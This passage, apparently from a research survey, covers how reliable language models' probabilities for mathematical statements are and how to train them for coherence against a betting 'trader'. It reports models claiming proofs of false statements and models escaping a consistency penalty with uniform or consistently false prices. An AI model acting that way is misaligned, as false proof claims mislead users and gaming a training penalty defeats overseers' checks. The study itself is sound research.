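A real contract would also need to define success more exactly. The researchers asked for problems that the model could settle in one or two focused sessions, but the model's original list assumed several weeks of work, and the paper doesn't report how much effort went into each problem. Other people settled three of the 87 problems after the forecasts, so a share that paid if anyone settled the problem would have paid on 12 problems instead of nine.

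### How often conjectures get settled

Several collections of conjectures give base rates for bets on whether a conjecture will be settled. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave language models 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and accepted only a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 conjectures at random from recent preprints and counted the proofs and counterexamples that GPT models proposed. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of statements in Lean, including a fixed set of 100 open conjectures.

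| Source | Conjectures | What counts as settled | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski, best model at up to $50 each | 492 | Lean proof either way | 147 |
| Adamczewski, best model at up to $200 each | 100 | Lean proof either way | 44 |
| Jenne and colleagues, up to three attempts each | 200 | A model proposes a proof or counterexample | 125 |
| *Formal Conjectures*, any person or system | 100 | The project reclassifies it as solved | 17 |

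The highest rate comes from the weakest check, in which a new instance of the model that produced each answer reviewed it. These reviews accepted 84% of the 125 proposed answers, and no expert verified any of the answers. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading their counts as rates of newly solved problems. At least nine of the accepted proofs concerned conjectures that a later preprint had already settled.

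Someone betting on new discoveries should count only 14 of the 17 reclassified statements. Thirteen have formal proofs and one follows from another new result, but the other three turned out to be already settled in the literature.

The price of a bet that a model will settle a conjecture depends heavily on the model and its budget. AlphaProof Nexus, an earlier system, settled 44 of the same 492 integer-sequence conjectures (9%), while Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% at a similar cost per success, using much simpler search software. Adamczewski also found that the success rate rises by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. A forecast calibrated for one system could therefore be far too low for a later one.

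Refutations are common in the random sample, where the models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. One of the refuted integer-sequence conjectures, which Zhi-Wei Sun proposed in 2013, is that a certain sequence always stays below twice the nth prime minus 2. It fails at n = 550,172. A predictor that assigned it a probability near 1 after checking the first few thousand cases would have lost almost its whole stake.

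The balance between proofs and counterexamples also shifted as the models worked on harder cases. Each conjecture went to a stronger model only if the previous attempt had failed:

| Model | Proofs proposed | Counterexamples proposed | Proofs as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33 | 49 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 11 | 15 | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 11 | 6 | 65% |

If all these answers are correct and a predictor learns from the first row to price every conjecture at 0.40, a trader who buys shares in the 17 conjectures in the last row makes about 0.25 a share. The sample is small and the answers are unverified, but one would expect this pattern if false conjectures are often easier to settle than true ones.

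The overall frequency of truth is very uncertain because 75 of the 200 conjectures are unsettled. If all the proposed answers are correct, between 55 and 130 of the conjectures are true, so any average price from 0.275 to 0.65 could match the frequency of truth in this sample.

### Whether to settle the literal statement

Some of these refutations exploit loose wording. Jenne and colleagues found conjectures that a model had refuted with the trivial group or a one-vertex graph, cases the conjectures were probably meant to exclude. In the geometry study, one of the removed problems involved an equation with a parameter a. The model set a to 0, so every function satisfied the equation and a counterexample was easy to find.

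Translation into Lean can introduce errors too. One conjecture about integer sequences is that a sequence matches another one shown in a figure of a published paper. The Lean version defined the second sequence in terms of the first, so the model could prove the match in one line. *Formal Conjectures* reports an audit of 100 statements from its solved and supporting material. At least 14 didn't faithfully express the original, including four that nobody could prove as stated.

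Some published theorems are false when read literally. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 papers from a leading mathematics journal. In seven of them, AI audits found that the theorem was false as written because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. If a predictor priced all 50 literal statements at 0.99 and the other 43 were true, a seller would make an average of 0.13 a share. The same prices might be very accurate for the theorems the authors intended.

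A tester therefore has to say in advance whether bets settle on the literal or the intended statement. Using the literal statement allows automatic settlement, but it rewards a trader for spotting missing conditions. Using the intended statement requires a human judge. In the geometry study the choice made little difference to the seller. The gain falls from 0.51 to about 0.50 a share if both literal answers count as successes and the three unclear problems are restored as failures.

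### Proofs of false statements

Models also claim to have proved false statements. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered 504 competition problems so that each asked for a proof of a false statement, and an expert reviewed the changes. GPT-5 offered a proof 29.0% of the time, the lowest rate among ten models, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so 70.2% of the time. Language-model judges classified the responses, and their labels matched human labels in 95% of the cases the researchers checked.

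On problems that originally asked for a proof, GPT-5's rate was 38.9% overall, 21.5% when the model could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it couldn't. Its claims are therefore less reliable on problems it can't solve, where a user is also less likely to spot a mistake.

These figures limit how much an unchecked proof should raise a price. Suppose half the statements given to GPT-5 are true and it offers a proof of every true one. It also offers proofs of 38.9% of the false ones, so only 1/1.389, or 72%, of the statements it claims to prove are true. If a predictor priced each of these statements at 0.95, a seller would make about 0.23 a share on average. The gain would be larger if GPT-5 offered proofs of only some of the true statements.

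However, a claimed proof doesn't directly measure the probability the model would give a statement. The researchers told the model to prove each statement, and it might have complied even if it would have given the statement a low probability when asked directly. GPT-5 also dates from 2025, but *Beyond Benchmarks*, which covers newer models, reports that they still frequently claim to prove false statements.

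### Estimates inside theorem provers

A program that searches for formal proofs has to decide which partial proof to work on next. According to Adamczewski, AlphaProof Nexus has language models rank partial proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty, then combines the rankings into Elo scores like those used for chess players. These scores only compare partial proofs with one another, so a trader can't use them as prices.

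Other provers use a value network, which estimates how promising a position in the search is. If the network learns from the prover's own successes and failures, it predicts whether the prover will succeed. A true statement that the prover fails to prove counts as a failure in training. The network might reasonably give 0.20 to a hard statement and 0.10 to its negation, because the prover will probably prove neither. If someone used these numbers as probabilities of truth and sold shares at those prices, a trader could buy one share in each for a total of 0.30 and be sure to collect 1.

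A failed search is also hard to interpret because, as *MathlibLemma* (2026) points out, the statement may be valid but too difficult for the prover, or it may be missing a condition and so unprovable as written.

The estimate also has to be calibrated for the amount of search used. AlphaProof proved 43.1% of the 100 statements in the audit above with 1,000 search steps (called simulations) and 48.7% with 16,000. Forecasts calibrated for the shorter search would be too low for the longer one by an average of 5.6 percentage points. It is unclear whether anyone has published a calibration test of a value network, even for the event it is trained to predict.

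### Probabilities that a statement is true

A benchmark of only false statements can't measure calibration, because assigning every statement a probability of 0 gets a perfect Brier score. *Euston* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) avoided this by testing an open model with 8 billion weights on 200 true statements from preprints and 200 corrupted versions. The original model gave no readable verdict on 38% of the statements. When it did give one, it was right 47.6% of the time, about the same as guessing.

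After training on similar pairs, the model judged 63.75% of all the statements correctly. It had also become more likely to call statements false, and did so for 51.5% of the true ones. On a separate benchmark containing only false statements, its score on one test rose from 40.4% to 86.9%. Cheng and colleagues treat that rise with caution, because a model can achieve it just by answering "false" more often.

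A trader who bought when the trained model answered "true" and sold when it answered "false" would make about 0.14 per statement against a predictor that prices every statement at 0.50. About 70% of the statements that the model called true were true, as were 39% of those it called false. Someone who knew only the verdict should therefore price a statement at about 0.70 after a "true" and 0.39 after a "false". The model gave no probabilities, so the test can't show whether any probabilities it gave would have reflected how unreliable its "false" verdicts were.

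Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to say how confident it was that its own answers to arithmetic questions were correct, and tested these stated probabilities using a set of tasks called CalibratedMath. No published study seems to have asked current models how likely research-level statements are to be true and then scored the probabilities, although one may exist.

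The conjecture collections already provide much of the data for such a test. A tester could ask a model without tools for the probability that each of the 492 integer-sequence conjectures is true, then settle the bets on the 147 that have Lean proofs or refutations. The model's training data would have to end before those results appeared. With 147 independent bets, the standard error of a trader's average profit would be at most about 0.04 a share. The test could therefore detect an average overpricing of 0.15, but probably not one of 0.05. It would also cover only conjectures that today's models can settle for $50 or less, and the unsettled ones may be true at a different rate.

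## Training a model against a trader

If a tester can calculate how much a trader could win from a model, a developer can train the model to reduce that amount. Ordinary training on text doesn't do this, and can even reward a model for giving prices that guarantee the trader a profit.

### Two authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy shows the problem with two authors who write equal amounts of text and contradict each other. Suppose one always asserts that 0.999… equals 1 and the other always denies it. The first author writes formally 80% of the time and casually 20% of the time, and the second does the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a formal passage comes from the first author is

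(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

The probability that a casual passage asserts "0.999… equals 1" is 0.20. The best possible predictor of this text therefore assigns the claim a probability of 0.80 after a formal question and 0.20 after a casual one. Its average log loss on these assertions is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that assigns 0.50 in both styles, so training pushes the two probabilities apart.

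A trader can sell a share at 0.80 and buy one at 0.20. Both shares depend on the same claim, so the payouts cancel and the trader keeps 0.60. In general, if each author uses their usual style with probability (1 + r)/2, the prices are (1 + r)/2 and (1 − r)/2, which differ by r.

Dragonevskiy's theorem gives the sure profit as r, which is the gain from trading one share each way. Those two shares have a total stake of 2, but the paper's own measure, like that of Andrews and Sarkar, caps the total stake at 1. The sure profit per unit staked is therefore r/2, or 0.30 in the example. This slip doesn't affect the argument, and the training penalty later in the paper does divide by 2.

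More data or a larger network can't close the gap, because the model is already predicting the text as well as possible. Within either style its prices are coherent, since the prices of the claim and its denial sum to 1. The prices conflict only between styles, and log loss doesn't penalize that conflict because it scores each passage separately.

*Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* describes a related effect in models trained on artificial texts. These models judged each sentence by the proportion of authors who agreed with it, and their beliefs were less consistent when the texts were more diverse.

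### Whether the model has made a mistake

One could object that the model is right to use style. In the training text, style is evidence about who is writing, so 0.80 and 0.20 are the correct probabilities that the passage will go on to assert the claim. They don't have to match, because they are probabilities of two different events.

Dragonevskiy accepts this and replies that users choose their own wording. A student who asks casually whether 0.999… equals 1 doesn't make the claim less likely to be true. The student wants the probability that the claim is true, but training rewarded the model for estimating the probability that someone would write it. On a corpus like this one, no model can both imitate the text perfectly and give a claim the same price regardless of how it is worded.

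The reply depends on deciding in advance which wordings count as the same question, and some differences that look harmless carry information. If an exercise begins "Prove that N is prime", N is probably prime, whereas "Is N prime?" doesn't indicate the answer. Training a model to ignore that difference would discard evidence about whether N is prime.

The theorem also describes an ideal predictor of raw text. Developers train chat models further before releasing them, so researchers have to measure whether those models still base their probabilities on style.

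### Prices before training

Dragonevskiy tested four small language models on 600 groups of linked statements about capitals, ages, mountain heights, river lengths and fictional objects. The models were three versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, and SmolLM3, with 3 billion. Dragonevskiy had decided beforehand to abandon the project if the median sure profit was below 0.05 for every model. The medians ranged from 0.000 to 0.024, so by that rule the project should have ended.

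Dragonevskiy reanalyzed the data and found larger profits from trading between two versions of the same question, one asking for "yes" or "no" in Russian and the other for "true" or "false" in English. A trader who bought at the lower price and sold at the higher one would make an average of 0.151 per unit of stake against the 1.5-billion-weight model, 0.021 against the 3-billion one and 0.064 against the 7-billion one. A profit of 0.151 corresponds to an average gap of about 0.30 between the two prices.

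The two-author theorem predicts this kind of conflict, but Dragonevskiy chose the comparison after seeing the results and doesn't count it as a test of the theorem. The two formats also use different languages, so some of the gap may come from a small model understanding one language better than the other.

The profits were concentrated in a few subjects. For pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, or two phrasings of the same statement, the median profit against the largest model was 0.000 on capitals and ages, 0.43 on mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths. Such a pair can yield at most 0.50, when the model is certain of two incompatible answers.

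Even the reassuring medians may be misleading, because the largest model priced most statements close to 0 or 1, and such prices can be coherent even when wrong. Dragonevskiy concludes that some of the apparent improvement in larger models is only greater confidence.

### Adding the trader's profit to the loss

The training scheme, in its full version, minimises the sum of three terms:

task loss + λ × (trader's sure profit) + μ × (p − t)²

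The task loss is log loss on questions with known answers. The second term penalizes the model for any profit the trader can guarantee. If p is the price of a statement and q the price of its negation, that profit is |p + q − 1|/2. If p and p′ are the prices of one statement under two phrasings, it is |p − p′|/2. The last term is a Brier score on the traded statements whose truth value t is known. The numbers λ and μ set the weights of the terms.

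Suppose a statement is priced at 0.70 and its negation at 0.50. The trader's profit is 0.10, and the gradient of the penalty lowers both prices at the same rate, towards 0.60 and 0.40. The penalty is zero at those prices, and also at 0.50 and 0.50, 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, regardless of which statement is true. A model can therefore avoid the penalty by answering 0.5 to everything, or by assigning 1 to a consistent set of falsehoods and 0 to their negations.

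The Brier term removes both escapes for statements with known answers. If the statement is true and μ is 0.5, prices of 0.50 and 0.50 give a total loss of 0.25, prices of 0 and 1 give a loss of 1, and only prices of 1 and 0 give no loss. Statements about fictional objects get no Brier term, because 0.5 is an honest answer for them.

### What the training changed

Dragonevskiy first tried the scheme without the Brier term. Four runs trained the smallest Qwen model on the task loss and the profit penalty, and four control runs used the task loss alone. The median sure profit on negations was 0.003 with the penalty and 0.331 without it. But two of the four penalised runs did no better than chance on questions that required combining two comparisons, such as inferring that A is taller than C because A is taller than B and B is taller than C. Dragonevskiy found both kinds of collapse in these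 runs: prices of 0.5 everywhere, and extreme prices that were consistent with each other but no longer tracked which statements were true.

The second experiment added the Brier term, lowered λ from 1 to 0.3 and used ten runs. A later one removed the trader and kept the Brier term, to separate their effects:

| Training | Negation, median sure profit | Two phrasings, average sure profit |
|---|---|---|
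| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Task loss | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Task loss and Brier term | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Task loss, Brier term and profit penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The Brier term caused part of the fall in negation profit from 0.282 to 0.0015. It pulls the price of a true statement towards 1 and the price of its negation towards 0, so the two sum to roughly 1 even without the penalty. On its own, the Brier term cut the negation profit by a factor of 2.4, and the penalty cut what remained by a factor of about 80. The Brier term did not reduce conflicts between phrasings, so the improvement there came from the penalty. The remaining profit of 0.041 means that the prices of two phrasings still differed by about 0.08 on average.

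This time, making the models more coherent didn't reduce their accuracy much. The penalised models answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2% for the control runs, and 91.4% of the chained comparisons, compared with 94.0%. Eight of the ten runs met Dragonevskiy's standard for avoiding collapse. But the second experiment also saved the model every 200 steps and kept the version with the best combination of accuracy and coherence on separate questions. That selection may have prevented some collapses, so the Brier term may not be the only reason the runs were stable.

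A low median can also hide large conflicts. Dragonevskiy repeated the experiment on Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights from another developer. The median sure profit on negations fell almost to zero, while the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076. Half the pairs would yield almost nothing, but a trader who bet on every pair would still do well against that model.

The training carried over to some relations that it hadn't covered. Although the trader could bet only on pairs during training, its average profit on groups of three linked comparisons was 0.0015 after training with the penalty, compared with 0.020 after training on the task loss alone. Dragonevskiy had predicted that training against traders limited to two statements wouldn't help with three. In the Phi model, most of the improvement also remained when the negation was reworded, with a median profit of 0.0052 compared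 with 0.126 for the control.

Dragonevskiy also trained a small network to be the trader, replacing the formula that had picked the best bets so far. The network had to divide its stake among eight pairs, four genuine and four decoys that linked unrelated statements. It saw the prices and superficial features such as shared words, and learned to put about 75% of its stake on the genuine pairs, up from about 50%. Training against this network made the language model about as coherent as training against the formula did, but the model's accuracy on chained comparisons was lower and more variable, averaging 73.5%. A learned trader matters for ordinary text, where nobody has listed the pairs in advance.

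For the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the negation profit fell from 0.118 to 0.000, but the profit between phrasings fell only from 0.059 to 0.030, which narrowly missed Dragonevskiy's target. One of the four runs collapsed to near-chance accuracy on facts, and another just missed the stability standard. Halving λ or raising μ to 0.8 avoided the collapse in two runs each, which is too few to show that the problem is solved.

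All these figures come from one single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The models are small, and the statements come from templates about everyday facts. Dragonevskiy dated and kept the files of preregistered targets, with no outside registry to confirm the dates. The negation result is large enough, and appears in enough runs, to be fairly convincing for questions of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence about frontier models or mathematics.

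### Other ways to train for consistency

Dragonevskiy's trader chooses from a list of pairs. *Revealed Rationality* proposes using the full linear program as the penalty, so that the trader can combine bets on every statement in a chosen set. If bᵢ is the number of shares of statement i in the best set of bets, the sure profit changes at the rate −bᵢ as the price of that statement rises. Gradient descent therefore raises the prices of the shares the trader buys and lowers the prices of those the trader sells. In the earlier example about a digit of pi, this moves the three prices towards the nearest coherent ones.

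The proposal includes no training experiments. It recommends giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because probabilities stated in different roles needn't agree. Different probabilities for paraphrases of the same question would still count as violations. A second model could search for sets of questions that expose new conflicts. The paper stresses that developers would need to combine the penalty with other training signals.

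Training on outcomes alone may also make forecasts more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* cites work by Chandak and colleagues that used reinforcement learning, rewarding a model's forecasts based on how events turned out. This reduced inconsistencies between the forecasts, even though consistency was not part of the reward.

A model can also learn from its own text. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained models from scratch on an artificial language that can express only the order of 200 objects. Fifteen simulated authors wrote the texts, each with consistent beliefs that partly contradicted the others'. For 300 steps, each model then generated text from its firmest beliefs and trained on the sentences it had generated most confidently, mixed with some of the original texts.

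This self-training reduced violations of the multiplication rule for conditional probabilities. It had no effect on negation, because the prices of a statement and its negation already summed to about 1. It also did not improve how well the models followed entailments on average. They often remained unsure of a statement after reading premises that implied it.

Some of the violations that Betz and Richardson count don't give a trader a sure profit. They count a violation when the price of "a comes before c" is less than the price of "a comes before b" times the price of "b comes before c". Suppose three authors give the orders abc, bca and cab, and a model prices each claim by the fraction of authors who accept it. "a comes before b" and "b comes before c" cost 2/3 each, and "a comes before c" costs 1/3, which is less than 4/9. These prices are an average over three consistent orders, so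 they allow no Dutch book. A fall in this measure therefore doesn't always mean a fall in sure profit.

The model can't learn from self-training which author was right, but self-training can spread a new fact through related beliefs. Betz and Richardson taught their models a statement that contradicted the original texts, and the models adopted it and adjusted other beliefs to fit. When the researchers replaced the freshly generated text with a sample of the model's old beliefs, its prices lost almost all their information. This collapse was much like the first kind in Dragonevskiy's experiment.

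Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat all such methods as versions of one idea. Standard training scores each answer separately, so they propose adding a score for whole groups of related answers. A developer could make consistency a strict constraint, penalize violations, or pull the model towards the nearest consistent set of answers. They warn that a model may score well by giving overly cautious answers that avoid contradiction by committing to little, and recommend keeping the ordinary training objective as well.

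In a related experiment, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026, *Self-CTRL*) rewarded agreement between a model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour. They taught a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins with different biases, but told it the biases of only 50. They then used reinforcement learning on 40 of the other 50, rewarding the model when the bias it stated predicted its own simulated flips. On the remaining ten coins, the stated biases came to match the true ones with an R² of 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match. Training directly on the true biases of the 40 coins gave 0.69.

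The reward protects the model from someone who bets on what the model will do, but it doesn't make the prices of logically linked statements consistent. The model could also earn the reward while holding a wrong belief about a coin, if its own flips had the same error.

### Correcting prices without training

A simpler alternative is to leave the model unchanged and move its prices to the nearest coherent ones before anyone sees them. This removes every conflict within the group and, by the theorem of Predd and colleagues, can also improve the group's total Brier score in every case.

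Dragonevskiy tried this on the untrained 1.5-billion-weight model with 206 pairs of statements. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of phrasings of the same statement. The fall doesn't contradict the theorem, because accuracy measures only whether a price is on the correct side of 0.5. Suppose a true statement is priced at 0.55 under one phrasing and 0.35 under the other. The correction moves both prices to 0.45, which lowers the average Brier score from 0.3125 to 0.3025 but turns one right answer into a wrong one.

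Dragonevskiy points out that training against the trader gave better accuracy than the correction. That comparison favours training, because the trained model had also learned from thousands of labelled examples while the corrected one had not. A fairer test would apply the correction to a model trained on the task loss alone.

To make a correction, the system has to find all the related statements and get their prices every time someone asks about one of them. Training does this work once and also helps with a question asked on its own, but it gives no guarantee for any particular group of statements. A developer can use both methods.

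### What each method would need in mathematics

Dragonevskiy's templates supplied the truth values of some statements and the relations between others. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can supply both. A checked proof or refutation gives the label for the Brier term. Formal negations and checked implications give the relations for the profit penalty. If P implies Q but has a higher price than Q, the trader's profit is half the difference between the prices.

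A developer can train a model on the logical relations between statements without knowing whether the statements are true. For example, mathematicians have proved many statements equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, an open conjecture about the distribution of the primes. A model should give all of them the same price, and a developer could penalise any difference.

The penalty is also most dangerous for open conjectures. A model could price the Riemann hypothesis and all its equivalents at 0.01, or at 0.50, and incur no penalty, and no Brier term would apply. Accuracy checks on settled statements might not reveal this collapse, because of the selection problem described earlier. Holding back conjectures settled after the model's training data ended would be only a partial safeguard.

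Correct labels don't remove the effect of style either. Suppose 80% of the formally worded statements in a training set are true, but only 40% of the casual ones are. A predictor that can't work out whether a hard statement is true will price it at 0.80 if it is worded formally and 0.40 if it is worded casually. The developer can remove this clue by including each labelled statement in both styles. But the two versions must mean the same thing, and the audits of Lean translations described earlier found that they sometimes don't. A bad translation would train the model to treat statements with different meanings as equivalent.

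The full linear program needs a list of the possible cases, which a checker can help shorten by confirming that certain combinations are contradictory. Checking coherence is NP-complete, which becomes a problem for long lists, so in practice the trader would have to bet on small groups of statements. A developer would also have to choose how deep the relations should go, because penalizing the model for violating a recent theorem also teaches it that theorem.

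For self-training, the checker could discard false statements and invalid steps from the text that a model generates. At least for statements with short enough proofs, this would supply the connection to truth that Betz and Richardson's method lacks. The method of *Self-CTRL* suits a different bet, on whether a model will prove a statement within a fixed budget. The model could state its probability of success, make repeated attempts, and earn a reward when that probability matches the fraction of attempts that pass the checker. This would train the kind of forecast on which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra did badly in the geometry study, but it would not train the model to estimate the probability that the statement is true.

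A program that corrects a model's prices after the fact needs no labels, and it can use a theorem on the day someone proves it. If a checker confirms that P implies Q, and the model has priced P above Q, the program can lower the price of P and raise the price of Q. A trained model keeps its old prices until the next round of training. Unlike the simple lookup described earlier, the program can also adjust the prices of related statements that nobody has settled. It still has to find the relevant relations, and it will leave the model's price for an open conjecture unchanged if no relation links that conjecture to anything settled.
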